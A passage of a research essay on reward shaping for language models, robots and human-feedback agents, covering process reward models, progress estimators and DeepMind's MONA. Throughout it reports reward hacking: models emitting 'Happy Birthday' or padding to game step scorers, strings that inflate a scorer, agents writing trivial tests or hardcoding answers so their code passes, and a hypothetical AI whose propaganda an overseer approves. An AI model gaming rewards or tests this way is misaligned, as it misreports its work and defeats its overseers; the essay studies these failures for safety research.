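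The prover must be neither too weak nor too strong. A very weak prover fails whatever the step, and a very strong one succeeds whatever the step, so in both cases the change is close to zero. One way to make a stronger prover is to let a model try K times and count a success if any attempt is right. If a single attempt succeeds with probability q, the prover succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − q)ᴷ

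Suppose a single attempt has a 10% chance of solving the problem after one step and a 30% chance after another, a gap of 20 points. With four attempts, the chances that at least one succeeds are 34% and 76%, so the gap grows to 42 points. With 32 attempts, they are 97% and almost 100%, so the gap shrinks to 3 points. When Setlur and colleagues used provers that make several attempts to guide a search for solutions, four attempts worked better than two or 32.

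They also trained two versions of Google's Gemma model, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, by rewarding progress as well as the final answer. Both became more than 7% more accurate than versions trained with a learned score for the final answer alone, and needed about a sixth as much training data to reach the same accuracy. This is much stronger evidence than the results with Clip and Delta that step rewards can speed up learning.

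In a separate test, Setlur and colleagues rewarded each step for the prover's chance of success after it, rather than for how much the step changed that chance. The model learned to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". A capable prover can solve the problem with or without this step, so the step earned a high reward although it achieved nothing. Rewarding the change would have given it a reward of about zero.

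In theory, the two rewards should have had the same effect in this experiment, because each step received credit only for its own score, and subtracting the previous score lowers the credit for every possible next step by the same amount. A policy that gave correct answers was also available and earned more reward. Setlur and colleagues attribute the failure to noise in training. A model learns from a limited sample of steps, and subtracting the previous score makes the updates less noisy. The model failed because it got stuck on an early habit, not because the reward favored the wrong policy.

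### Rewarding the lowest score

Cheng and colleagues found that summing can also fail when the scores come from human judgements of correctness. In one nine-step solution they print, the first three steps contained only thinking about the problem and scored 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99. The scores for the other six, which contained the working for the answer, added up to −0.17 because four were negative. A model rewarded with the sum would have received 2.71 for stopping after the third step and 2.54 for finishing.

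The scorer probably misjudged at least some of the low-scoring steps, which Cheng and colleagues describe as incorrect. The problem was to rotate the complex number 2 + √2 − (3 + 3√2)i by 45 degrees around 2 − 3i, and the solution's answer, 6 − 5i, is right.

Models trained on the sum learned to plan solutions without carrying them out. Including a reward for correct answers didn't prevent this. After 80 training steps, the models averaged about 30% on five mathematics tests, compared with 39.5% before training.

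Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the lowest score. Every step up to the worst one gets credit for the worst score, and later steps get none. In the nine-step example, this makes stopping early even more rewarding, because the lowest score is 0.75 after three steps and −0.70 at the end. The benefit comes from how the model learns from each step's credit. The three thinking steps get positive credit under the sum, so the model becomes more likely to repeat them, but negative credit under the lowest score, because a bad step follows, so it becomes less likely to write any of the solution.

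This kept training stable for more than 200 steps. The model reached an average of 49.3% across five tests, compared with 48.3% when trained only on whether its answers were correct. On one of the tests, it reached the same accuracy in about 30% as many training steps. A version also rewarded for correct answers on a tenth of the problems averaged 53.3%, but nearly all of this lead came from a single test. On the other four, the three versions' averages were within one percentage point of each other.

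Every model trained on step scores alone eventually exploited them. At step 270 of one run, the model began to answer problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The scorer rated these openings highly because it reads a solution from left to right, so its scores don't depend on whether anything follows. Checking the answers to a tenth of the problems prevented this. But in a run that combined this check with doubled step rewards, the model began to write long, repetitive solutions that still ended in a correct answer, and training collapsed within five updates of this change. When the researchers counted such solutions as wrong, the model began to repeat itself in ways their repetition check missed, such as with near-synonyms.

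Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, found that rewarding the lowest step score failed in much the same way with a different scorer, which looks for the first error in a solution. They trained a small model on problems from AIME, a difficult US competition, with no reward for correct answers. Within 100 training steps, the model earned the maximum reward of 1.0, while its accuracy dropped to 0%. It answered every problem with the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

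### When meaningless text raises the score

In the worked example, the reward is the change in score, so an empty step earns nothing because it leaves the score the same. A learned scorer can mistakenly give a different score after an empty step.

Tiwari and colleagues searched for strings of 100 tokens (short pieces of text) that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The scores came from Skywork, a small process reward model that estimates the chance of success. The strings consisted mostly of formatting marks and connecting words such as "Therefore". On problems not used in the search, adding the string raised the average score from 0.305 to 0.924. An agent rewarded for the change in score would therefore have received about 0.6 for adding it. With a larger version of the same model, the average rise was only about 0.06.

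The researchers also trained a model using the small Skywork scorer's score for the last step as the only reward. This score equals the starting score plus the sum of the changes in score from step to step, so the experiment comes close to rewarding only those changes, with no reward for a correct answer. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%.

AIME problems are so hard for a model of this size that it might have made little progress with any reward, so the low accuracy is less informative than it looks. A further test examined where the reward came from. On new problems, training raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641. When the researchers reworded the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics, the score fell to 0.472, so style accounts for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The rest of the gain remained after rewording, but it can't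 have come mainly from correct answers, because the model gave hardly any.

Potential-based shaping would cancel any reward the model gained from a meaningless string, but without a reward for correct answers, the model would have nothing to learn from. A designer who can't check answers therefore has to let the final score count toward the reward, and the model can then gain reward from the scorer's mistakes.

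### Developers who gave up on step scores

DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing its reasoning model R1, but dropped them early. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), as summarised in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), explains that it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. DeepSeek also says that a learned step reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and that developers have to keep retraining the reward model. It trained R1-Zero, an earlier version of R1, with simple rules that checked the answer and the format.

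"Inevitably" is too strong as a general claim, though it fits what Cheng and colleagues saw when they trained models on step scores alone. Their models trained stably when a tenth of the problems had checked answers, and Setlur and colleagues' models improved when they added progress to the reward for the final answer.

The problem of defining a step has proved harder to avoid. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports attempts to divide solutions into steps at sentence endings, line breaks or special tags. The researchers scored the steps with another language model, with rules that checked intermediate results, or with measures of the model's uncertainty. None of these designs helped any of the three model sizes on either of the two datasets. Even plausible-looking step rewards were specific to one type of task, such as linear algebra, and didn't carry over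 to logical inference.

### Rewards for each turn

Language-model agents work in turns. In each turn, an agent might search for a document, run a program or ask the user a question, then see the result. A turn is easier to identify than a step of reasoning, which removes one of DeepSeek's objections. But agents can also pad their work with extra turns, so the choice between sums and changes still matters.

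*Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) compares its method with several alternatives. Two of them divide a single final reward among the turns of a conversation with a user, one at random and the other according to a language model's judgment of how much each turn contributed. In both, the shares add up to the final reward, so a conversation that earns 1 earns the same total whether it takes three turns or thirty. A third rewards changes in a learned value estimate.

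*Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (2026) rewards an agent's individual turns when nobody can check its answers. The agent attempts a task several times, and the method groups the final answers by meaning. A turn earns reward if it makes the agent's eventual answer more likely, with more weight for groups that the method rates as more credible. As in potential-based shaping, the agent can't gain by leaving a state and returning to it. But here the change from start to end is the only reward. If most attempts agree on a wrong answer, the agent could earn reward for moving towards it.

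When someone can check the outcome, the designer can add potential-based shaping to the true reward. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) applies the usual conditions for this shaping to agents that take many turns, and lets the potential depend on the whole history so far, not only on the latest turn.

A potential can also estimate something other than success. *Length Value Model* (2026) proposes one based on predicted length, which would give a model feedback on its progress without rewarding short answers as such. The paper also warns about potentials that change during training, a concern for scorers that developers have to keep retraining, like DeepSeek's.

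Some newer methods reward individual tokens without a separate scorer. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distilled Reward Shaping* (2026), the rewards come from a version of the agent that sees extra information during training. The agent doesn't need this information after training.

### Whose expectations the scores contain

The hypothesis concerns states that a human values, but in most of these experiments no person judged the steps. Instead, each step's score was computed as a forecast of how well a language model would do from that point. If that model is bad at algebra but good at trying numbers until one fits, a step towards trying numbers gets a high score, even if a person would have rearranged the equation. Such scores may help a model complete the task, but they don't specifically reward completing it as a person would.

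Setlur and colleagues don't regard this as a fault. They argue that a model may have to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach an answer, and that a reward should allow such steps if they lead to more correct answers. A person labelling each step would mark many of them down. A designer may therefore have to choose between human labels, which push the model towards solving problems as a person would, and computed scores, which push it towards completing the task.

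The experiments with human labels come closest to testing the hypothesis, though people labeled steps for correctness rather than estimating their value. Even so, models stopped solving the problems when Cheng and colleagues added up the scores.

Some of the failures are scoring errors and do not reflect what people or models expect to happen next. Probably no one labelled "Happy Birthday" as a good step in a mathematics solution. The scorer was trained on ordinary solutions and scored text wrongly when it was unlike anything in its training data, as the Atari reward models did with unfamiliar play. A more accurate scorer would help with these errors but not with padding, because even a perfectly accurate value estimate gives a high score to an empty step in a promising solution.

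The results of Setlur and colleagues also show that useful guidance does not require the most accurate judgement. The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for training both Gemma models, including the larger one. The models in training became better at the task than the prover within a few updates, but its judgement of their progress continued to help them.

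## Robots rewarded for estimated progress

Researchers train *progress estimators* to give robots more guidance than a single reward at the end of a task. These models estimate from camera images how much of the task is done. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) lists uses for them besides reward, such as monitoring robots, filtering training data and choosing actions.

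Of four systems published in 2024 and 2025, two use these estimates only to pick out good actions, and two reward the robot for changes in them. None rewards the robot for the estimate itself.

### How an estimator learns to judge progress

One method uses recordings of demonstrations, mostly by people operating a robot by remote control. Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, trained a model to predict from an image in a recording how many time steps remained until the goal. If every step before the goal has a reward of -1, the value of a state is minus the number of steps remaining, so the prediction is a value estimate with its sign reversed. This is the value under the demonstrators' policy, not the best policy, so if the demonstrators were slow, the model will predict that the rest of the task will take a long time.

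Such predictions can be very sensitive to small changes. In one simulated test, a socket began to slip from a robot's grip. The slip was barely visible from one camera and invisible from the other three, but the model immediately predicted a much wider range of possible finishing times.

Other estimators predict the fraction of the task completed. The simplest label for frame *t* of a demonstration with *T* frames is *t*/*T*, which expresses the number of steps left on a different scale. *ProgAgent* (2026) learns a similar fraction from unlabelled expert videos. *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had people mark the key moments in each demonstration and gave every stage between them an equal share of the progress, so a short but crucial stage counts as much as a long one.

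A general-purpose model can also estimate progress without training on robots. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (2024), Ma, Hejna and colleagues gave 30 frames from a robot video to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a vision-language model (one that takes both images and text), and asked what percentage of the task was complete in each frame. When the frames were in order, the percentages tended to rise steadily even if the robot failed, an error that *ROVER* (2025) describes as hallucinated progress. Ma and colleagues therefore shuffled every frame except the first, so that the model had to judge each image by its content.

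They then scored how well the percentages recovered the true order of the frames, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The average score was 0.74 on one well-known set of demonstrations. On 250 harder tasks for two-armed robots, the median was only 0.12, or 0.37 when they first gave the model an example of the same task.

Progress estimates learned from demonstrations are closer to the hypothesis than most scores used for language models, because they predict how soon a person in the robot's position would finish. Most of the language model scores predict how well another model would do.

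### Choosing which actions to copy

Ma and colleagues used their estimates to decide which parts of human demonstrations a robot should copy most closely. A movement counted for more in training if estimated progress rose after it. The robot received no reward, so it could not gain any by waiting.

They tested this on seven real tasks with ten trials each. Weighting the movements helped on four tasks, made no difference on one and hurt on two. The score for closing a laptop rose from 6.5 to 9 out of 10, but the score for removing gears fell from 7 to 4.67. In both tasks where the score fell, the overhead camera didn't show progress clearly. With so few trials, some of these differences could be due to chance.

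The robotics company Physical Intelligence uses estimates in a similar way to train robots on their own attempts. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) had robots practise making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes, and people recorded whether each attempt succeeded. The true reward was −1 per step, with a large penalty at the end of a failed attempt. A value model learned to predict the total reward remaining in an attempt.

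Their method, RECAP, uses these predictions to estimate the advantage of each recorded action over the robot's usual behaviour. It labels the better actions "Advantage: positive" and the rest "Advantage: negative". The robot's policy trains on all the actions with their labels. When the robot is working, the policy always receives the positive label, so it produces the kind of action that had that label in training.

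Because every step costs 1, waiting scores worse than moving on, however promising the position.

After practice, the robots completed more than twice as many espresso drinks and difficult laundry items per hour, and failed about half as often. They succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except the difficult laundry. Most of the remaining box assembly failures happened because the robot ran out of time.

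These comparisons are with the same model before practice, so the gains include the effects of extra data and, in some tasks, corrections by people who took over the controls. But when robots practised folding T-shirts and shorts without corrections, they completed 50% more items per hour after two rounds. Two other training methods barely improved on the starting model with the same data. One of them, the kind of weighting that Ma and colleagues had used, produced a much slower robot. The way RECAP uses the value estimates therefore seems to matter, though no test removed the estimates altogether.

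*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study with 96 robots, adapted RECAP as a baseline. It trained a separate value model for each task and labelled only the top 30% of actions as positive.

### Rewarding the change in steps to go

Ghasemipour and colleagues used their estimator as a reward. At each step, the robot received

reward = estimated steps to go before the action − estimated steps to go after it

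They tested this on real robots that push blocks around a table. Robots that had only copied demonstrations succeeded about 62% of the time, even with four times as many demonstrations. After about 20 hours of practice with the new reward, they succeeded about 87% of the time. One person supervised three or four robots at once.

The researchers then replaced the blocks with a banana, which was not in the robot demonstrations. Eight hours of practice raised the success rate from 63% to 85%, and the robots learned to push the banana at its middle or its tips so that it didn't spin.

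No robot in these tests practised with a reward for success alone, so the results don't separate the benefit of the progress reward from the benefit of practice. The quality of the estimator did matter in simulation, where robots that started from the same policies improved much less when their reward came from an estimator without the usual pretraining on images and text.

This reward leaves out the γ of potential-based shaping. If V is the value, or minus the steps to go, the reward splits into two parts:

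V(s′) − V(s) = (1 − γ)V(s′) + [γV(s′) − V(s)]

The part in brackets is potential-based, so it doesn't change which policy is best. The other part rewards the robot for being in a state according to that state's value, as in the hypothesis. But every value here is negative until the robot reaches the goal. With γ at 0.9, as in these experiments, the robot in effect receives a penalty at every step equal to a tenth of the number of steps remaining, and only finishing stops the penalties. In the corridor, the rewards were positive, and finishing ended them.

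A robot ten steps from the goal earns a discounted total of about 6.5 by moving steadily towards it and 0 by standing still. An attempt ended when the estimator predicted that almost no steps were left, when time ran out or when the supervisor stopped it. Training after performance had peaked could lower the success rate, and the researchers didn't establish why.

### Adding a reward for success

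Tan and colleagues derived essentially the same equation but drew the opposite conclusion. Their estimator rates progress from 0 to 1, so the part outside the brackets is positive, and they argue that a robot will find a state with high progress and stay there. The choice of scale can't cause this by itself, because adding a constant to every value doesn't affect the changes between them. On either scale, the robot earns 0 for standing still and more for finishing.

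However, the last bit of progress earns little, so a robot may avoid risking the progress it has. Suppose it is holding a peg over a hole at 90% progress. An attempt to insert the peg works half the time. Otherwise the peg rolls away, and progress drops to 30% with no time left to recover. Trying earns either 0.1 or −0.6, an average of −0.25, so the robot earns more by waiting.

Tan and colleagues therefore combined a reward of 1 for success with potential-based shaping. If the potential drops to zero when an attempt ends, trying to insert the peg now earns 0.1 if it succeeds and −0.9 if it fails, an average of −0.4. Waiting until time runs out earns −0.9, so trying is better.

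They tested the combination on eight real tasks, such as capping a pen and folding a towel. Robots trained this way succeeded 95.2% of the time, compared with 68.0% when rewarded only for success. In simulation, the final success rates were almost equal, at 81.0% and 79.9%, but the robots with shaping needed about 30% fewer attempts to get close to those rates. This fits the theorem that shaping can affect only how fast an agent learns. Real robots can make far fewer attempts, so faster learning may determine whether they master a task at all.

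On three of the real tasks, the researchers also trained robots without potential-based shaping. Success fell from 85.0% to 41.3%, because the robots reached "good-enough" states and stopped. This is the clearest case of stalling in a real robot rewarded for progress. But the reward that Tan and colleagues warn against, the plain change in estimated progress, lacks both γ and the reward for success. If they used it in this test, the result doesn't show which omission lowered the success rate. In the peg example, a reward of 1 for success would make trying worthwhile even without γ.

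Newer systems also combine the two rewards. *Event2Reward* (2026) sets the potential to zero when the task ends. *AtomicRL* (2026) instead gives no shaping reward for the last step, so a robot that runs out of time keeps the credit for its progress. But it fades out the shaping reward during training.

### A running humanoid

An older experiment did reward a robot for being in good states, though it used hand-written measures of posture rather than learned estimates of progress. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023), Jeon, Heim and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to run at commanded speeds. They added rewards for keeping its body upright and 0.6 metres above the ground, and for keeping its legs aligned. *Direct shaping* rewarded the robot at every step for how well it met these aims, while the alternative rewarded it for improving.

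Over ten runs of each kind, robots rewarded for improving learned only slightly faster and ended with a slightly higher score on the running task itself. Their results had a variance of 0.95 between runs, compared with 1.9 for direct shaping and 2.0 without hints. Without hints, the robot tended to run with its legs turned inward, and both kinds of shaping corrected this. Its average height was 0.596 metres with direct shaping, almost exactly the target, and 0.639 metres when it was rewarded for improving.

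The methods differed most when the researchers varied the weight of each hint from a tenth of its tuned value to ten times that value. This had little effect on robots rewarded for improving, but robots with heavy direct shaping ran worse in order to satisfy the hint. A heavy reward for staying upright was especially harmful because a running body naturally leans and sways.

With its tuned weights, direct shaping did no serious harm, and the robot followed the commanded speeds well. Running has no end point that the robot could delay reaching, and the robot can keep a good posture while it runs. Unlike the agent at the instrumental goal, it doesn't have to give up a rewarded state to do the task.

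The version that rewarded improvement wasn't strictly potential-based, because Jeon and colleagues set γ to 1 in the shaping reward while the robot's γ was 0.99. They did so because discounting made training unstable. By the equation above, the mismatch leaves a hundredth of the direct reward in place, which may help explain why even heavy weights had so little effect.

### Unfamiliar images

An estimator trained mostly on successful demonstrations has little data on dropped objects and awkward grips, which are common when a robot learns by trial and error. Suppose a robot is 20 steps from its goal when its arm blocks the camera, and the estimator wrongly predicts 2 steps to go. If the reward is the reduction in predicted steps to go, the robot immediately earns 18. With γ at 0.9, moving to the goal at a normal pace earns a discounted total of only about 8.8. The robot therefore has an incentive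 to block the camera again and stay in that position.

With potential-based shaping, this gain would eventually cancel out, though the mistake could still slow learning. When Tan and colleagues used their estimator without first showing it a demonstration of the new task, it sometimes rewarded poor actions and penalised good ones, and the success rate was 63.2% instead of 85.0%.

They propose an optional check that compares the current image with both the starting image and the goal. In familiar situations, the two estimates of progress tend to agree. With the settings from their simulations, estimates of 0.72 and 0.78 get a weight of 0.88, while estimates of 0.6 and 0.9 get a weight of 0.04. The check can't help if both comparisons are wrong in the same way.

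Another remedy is to train the estimator on the robot's own mistakes. Amin and colleagues updated their value model after each round of practice, using both failed and successful attempts. As with the Atari reward models that kept receiving labels, this gives the researchers a chance to correct the estimator in situations the robot has started to reach.

The success with the banana shows that an estimator can estimate progress correctly even with an unfamiliar object. Ghasemipour and colleagues still regard failures outside the demonstrations as a key challenge, especially when no demonstration shows how to recover.

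### States that look nearly finished

Some unfinished states look almost the same as finished ones. In a simulated task, Ghasemipour and colleagues found that their cameras couldn't show whether a peg had reached the end of its socket. They added a small reward that the robot received only when the simulator confirmed success.

General-purpose models also make this mistake. Tan and colleagues asked several models to classify 180 recorded attempts as successful, partly successful or failed. GPT-5 classified 83.9% correctly and often mistook near misses for successes. The researchers' own estimator classified 92.8% correctly with several cameras. With one camera, its accuracy fell to 83.9%, partly because the robot's hand could hide the object.

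If a robot could hold such a state and receive that state's estimated progress as reward at every step, a time limit would cap the reward for waiting but not remove the incentive to wait. Holding a state at 95% progress for the last 100 steps of an attempt would earn 95, while finishing at once would earn 1.

The systems that worked made finishing more attractive in other ways:

| System | How it uses the estimate | Why finishing is better than waiting |
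|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Gives more weight to some demonstrated movements | The robot copies people who finished |
| Amin and colleagues | Labels actions as better or worse | Every extra step costs 1 |
| Ghasemipour and colleagues | Rewards the change | Standing still earns 0, and finishing brings the steps to go to zero |
| Tan and colleagues | Adds potential-based shaping to a reward for success | Only success earns the extra 1 |

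All four also began with demonstrations of the task, so their robots didn't have to discover by accident how to finish it. In their real-world experiments, Tan and colleagues kept rewarding the robot during practice for staying close to the demonstrated actions, which makes it less likely to wait a long time if the demonstrators didn't.

Even with demonstrations, someone or something must decide when a task is finished. Amin and colleagues had people judge each attempt. In real-world training, the two systems that used progress as a reward also used the progress estimator to decide whether the robot had succeeded. Tan and colleagues gave the full reward for success once estimated progress reached 95%, so a robot could earn it in a state that only looked finished. Potential-based shaping can't correct this error, because it is in the reward that is supposed to represent the task.

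## Agents that maximise human approval one step at a time

When people praise an action, they often have its later consequences in mind. An agent that adds up this praise over time counts those consequences twice, once in the person's forecast and again in its own total.

Suppose a person watching the four-square corridor scores every action by the return they expect to follow from it. With a discount factor of 0.9, stepping right scores 0.81 at B, 0.9 at C and 1 at D. All three scores count the same reward for entering the goal. If an agent walks from B to the goal, its discounted scores add up to 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.81 × 1 = 2.43, three times the walk's actual return of 0.81. The agent can get even more by not finishing. Standing still in D scores 0.9, because the person expects the agent to finish one step later, so an agent in D collects a discounted total of 9 by standing there forever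 but only 1 by finishing at once.

The alternative is to use each score only to choose the next action. In D the agent then enters the goal, because 1 is more than 0.9. This amounts to training on the scores with the agent's own γ set to 0. Researchers call an agent with γ at or near 0 *myopic*, or short-sighted. Even a small γ can make the agent delay. In D, waiting one step and then finishing earns 0.9 + γ, which is more than 1 whenever γ is above 0.1.

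### TAMER and similar systems

TAMER, the earlier method that the COACH researchers tried on a robot, picks the action with the highest predicted human feedback at each step. A person watches the agent and presses one key to reward it and another to punish it. People take a moment to react, so TAMER credits each key press to what the agent was doing a fraction of a second earlier.

Other systems gave some weight to later rewards. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, collected the discount factors from six earlier projects in which people trained agents by reward. The factors ranged from 0.7 to 0.99, whereas designers who program a reward rarely use one below 0.9. Even the agent with a factor of 0.99 was short-sighted, because it acted every 5 milliseconds and so gave a reward one second away a weight of only 13%. Knox and Stone were the first to point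 out this pattern, and they ran six experiments on how the discount factor affects learning from human feedback.

### A task that ends at the goal

Four of the experiments used a grid of 30 squares on which the shortest route to the goal takes 19 steps. Online workers had to teach a simulated robot to find water as fast as possible. As in TAMER, a model learned to predict their feedback. TAMER picks the action with the highest prediction, but here a planner maximised the total predicted feedback, using whatever discount factor the researchers chose. Knox and Stone call this VI-TAMER. The planner updated its values for all the squares about 40 times per step, so the agent nearly always made the best choice for the current predictions. Differences in success therefore came from the discount factor, not poor planning.

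In the first grid experiment, an attempt ended when the robot reached the goal, and training stopped after five successes or 300 steps. Success generally fell as γ rose. All 10 robots reached the goal five times with γ at 0, compared with 7 of 8 at 0.7, 5 of 10 at 0.9, and 1 of 7 at 1. These counts follow from the article's significance tests, which do not cover the fifth setting, 0.99.

The cause was a positive loop like those the dog trainers created. Of the 42 trainers, 35 gave feedback that contained at least one such loop. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a robot that averages 0.5 per step in a loop earns a discounted total of about 50, and reaching the goal may earn it less.

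Trainers of far-sighted robots seem to have noticed that praise did not work. All trainers gave more reward than punishment when the discount factor γ was 0, but most gave more punishment when it was 0.99 or 1. One trainer, whose robot had a γ of 0.9, reported that only the punishment key had any effect. Yet half of the trainers who mostly punished still created a loop in which the robot received more reward than punishment. Knox and Stone considered making all feedback negative, so that every loop would have a negative total reward. They rejected this because the robot would then end the task as quickly as possible, even by failing.

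They found the same pattern in Mountain Car, the task of rocking a car out of a valley. They trained new agents to maximise feedback that 19 people had previously given to TAMER agents. With γ at 1, all 19 new agents did as badly as possible on the test, and with γ at 0.99, 18 did. But these people had been teaching short-sighted agents and may have adapted their feedback to them, so the grid is the fairer test.

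### Sending the robot back to the start

Knox and Stone then repeated the grid experiment. The only change was that reaching the goal sent the robot back to the start, where it could keep earning reward. With γ at 0.99, 19 of 23 robots now reached the goal five times. With γ at 0.9, 14 of 20 did, and the rates for 0 and 0.7 were similar. With γ at 1, 12 of 23 did, but this setting makes little sense for a task without an end because the total reward can be infinite.

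The corridor shows why the change helps. Suppose a trainer gives 1 for each step right and −0.5 for each step left, and the agent's γ is 0.99. If entering the goal ends the task, an agent in D earns 1 by finishing and about 25 by moving back and forth between C and D forever. If entering the goal returns the agent to A, always walking right earns 1 at every step, for a total of 100, while the loop still earns about 25.

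Maximising approval one step at a time works because the trainer gives the correct action the highest score in every square. Restarting the task doesn't help if the feedback depends on how good a state is. In the three-state example, which also never ends, an agent rewarded for being in valuable states still stops at the instrumental goal.

### The case for far-sighted agents

A short-sighted agent learns what to do in each square but not what the goal is, so its trainer has to teach it every move. Knox and Stone wanted agents that could learn the goal itself. They blocked the best route two squares before the goal for robots that had mastered the continuing task. Of the 19 robots trained with γ at 0.99, 9 found another route, compared with 1 of 14 at 0.9, 1 of 12 at 1, and none with γ below 0.9.

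The researchers also tested the robots from ten starting squares that were not on the best route. With γ at 0.99, 18 of 19 robots reached the goal from all ten, and robots with a lower γ succeeded less often. Some of this advantage may have come from visiting those squares during training. Still, a robot that knows the goal could eventually find a better route than its trainer knows, which a robot that only repeats approved moves cannot do.

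These results relied on a planner that considers every square, which is impossible in a large task. Many learning methods mainly update their estimates for states near the agent. When Knox and Stone used a planner that works this way, with γ at 0.99, the median robot took 250 steps to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 70 with the earlier planner. All estimates started at 0, and the feedback, which was mostly positive, raised them wherever the robot had been, so it kept returning to familiar squares. Restarting the task no longer made a clear difference. In Mountain Car, restarting helped whenever γ was 0.3 or higher, but agents with γ above 0.9 still did badly.

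The last experiment added a pit that was closer to the start than the goal was. When falling into the pit or reaching the goal ended the attempt, robots with the weaker planner reached the goal ten times more often than robots with the stronger one. Knox and Stone suspected that the weaker planner was worse at finding positive loops. They recommended short-sighted agents for practical use and far-sighted ones as a goal for research.

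### MONA

Google DeepMind has since returned to short-sighted agents for reasons of safety. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, are concerned with *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns high reward in a way its designers would not want. They focus on hacks that take several steps, where an early action sets up a later exploit and nobody notices. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary training maximises the return, while MONA maximises

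r₁ + approval

Here r₁ is the immediate reward for an action, and the approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. In ordinary training, an agent learns from later rewards which early actions lead to more reward, whether or not anyone understands why. With MONA, training accounts for an action's later effects only through the overseer's approval. The overseer must judge the action without seeing its results, because otherwise the agent could again learn from results that nobody foresaw.

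### Code that has to pass the agent's own tests

In their main experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave a language model a programming problem and asked it to write ten tests and then a program. A second language model rated the tests from 0 to 1 for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's score was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The test rating counted a tenth as much as the program's score. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and trained ten agents with each method.

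Both methods used the same rewards. In ordinary training, the reward for passing the tests reinforced both the program and the way the agent had written the tests, while in MONA it reinforced only the program.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agents typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, one of them tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. A MONA agent given the same problem wrote a program that sorted the list. Later in training, the ordinary agents tended to write programs that always returned the same answer. They earned more reward than the MONA agents but did worse on tests the researchers had kept back.

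The task was artificial in that the researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was already good at such problems and they wanted to leave room for improvement.

It is also not obvious why short-sightedness should prevent trivial tests, which are easy to write and deserve full marks if they are correct. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) put this to Lindner, one of the MONA researchers. Lindner replied that the rating model probably favoured thorough tests a little, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. Without that preference, nothing would have pushed the agent away from its initial habits or towards better tests. The team did not try a rating of correctness alone, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the approval.

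MONA also prevented multi-step hacks in two other experiments, one on loan decisions and one on a small grid with a camera.

### Plans the overseer cannot foresee

An agent that relies on a person's foresight will miss good plans that the person doesn't understand. Suppose the corridor has a side room next to B, with a hidden door that leads straight to the goal. This route takes two steps from B and returns 0.9, compared with 0.81 along the corridor. A person who doesn't know about the door expects the agent to come back out of the room, so they score entering it at only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.81, or 0.656. An agent that follows their scores therefore stays in the corridor, while an ordinary agent would eventually discover the door by trial and error. But if the door led to a faulty sensor that gave the reward without the agent reaching the goal, the ordinary agent would learn to exploit it, and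 the agent following the person's scores would avoid this by staying out of the room.

In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA could hardly have learned that move.

In the interview with Filan, Lindner answered that people can recognise many good ideas they would never have had. Lindner often sees this when reading students' research proposals, and thinks an agent trained on such judgements could become much better at research than its overseer. Filan, who follows computer Go, added that many of the surprising moves programs make become understandable after looking about ten moves ahead, in games of about 200 moves. He proposed training a Go program on the judgement of a strong amateur to see how far it can surpass that amateur. Lindner thought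 this an excellent experiment.

### When the approval is wrong

A short-sighted agent still has an incentive to make its current action look good. In the code experiment, some agents wrote programs that listed the expected answer to each test instead of solving the problem, and the length penalty was partly meant to discourage this. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step tricks are easier to detect than multi-step plans and usually do less harm.

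In 2020 the researcher Richard Ngo raised a problem that this argument does not answer. An overseer who approves an action has to imagine what will follow, and an imagined future can mislead them too. In Ngo's example, as Filan retells it, an AI writes the first paragraph of a book. The overseer approves the paragraph because they foresee that the book will sell well but not that it will be propaganda for AI. Lindner agreed that a perfect maximiser of approval could exploit this. He thought training was unlikely to find such a plan, because the first steps of a hack usually look odd to people and so get less approval than ordinary work.

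The danger is greatest when the overseer can predict that a plan will succeed but not how. This could happen if the overseer relied on a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes. Some traders might spot a hack and bet on a high reward, leading the overseer to approve the plan without knowing why they expected it to succeed. Farquhar and colleagues produced a similar failure when they based approval on the results that another, frozen model achieved after the agent's action. The agent still maximised approval one step at a time, but it learned to hack the reward again.

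In *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah add that the method offers no guarantees. Each step towards a disastrous hack might happen to look best. An agent might also develop its own goals and take an action that commits it to them, although the training doesn't reward this.

In the discussion below the post, a reader asked whether the agent would learn to please its judges without being useful. One reply was that an overseer's occasional mistakes need not build up. If they wrongly approve a click on a restaurant's menu when the agent should be booking a table, they can approve going back at the next step. The agent would be inefficient but not useless. This reply is convincing for slips of attention, but less so for false beliefs. The person who thought a robot could leave the grid on the left and reappear near the treasure would approve of the robot walking into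 the wall every time, unless they saw what happened.

### Foresight against safety

By design, MONA earns less measured reward than ordinary training can. It has an advantage only when that measure is wrong, as it was in the code experiment. Farquhar and colleagues intended it for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose hacks developers could probably still detect and correct.

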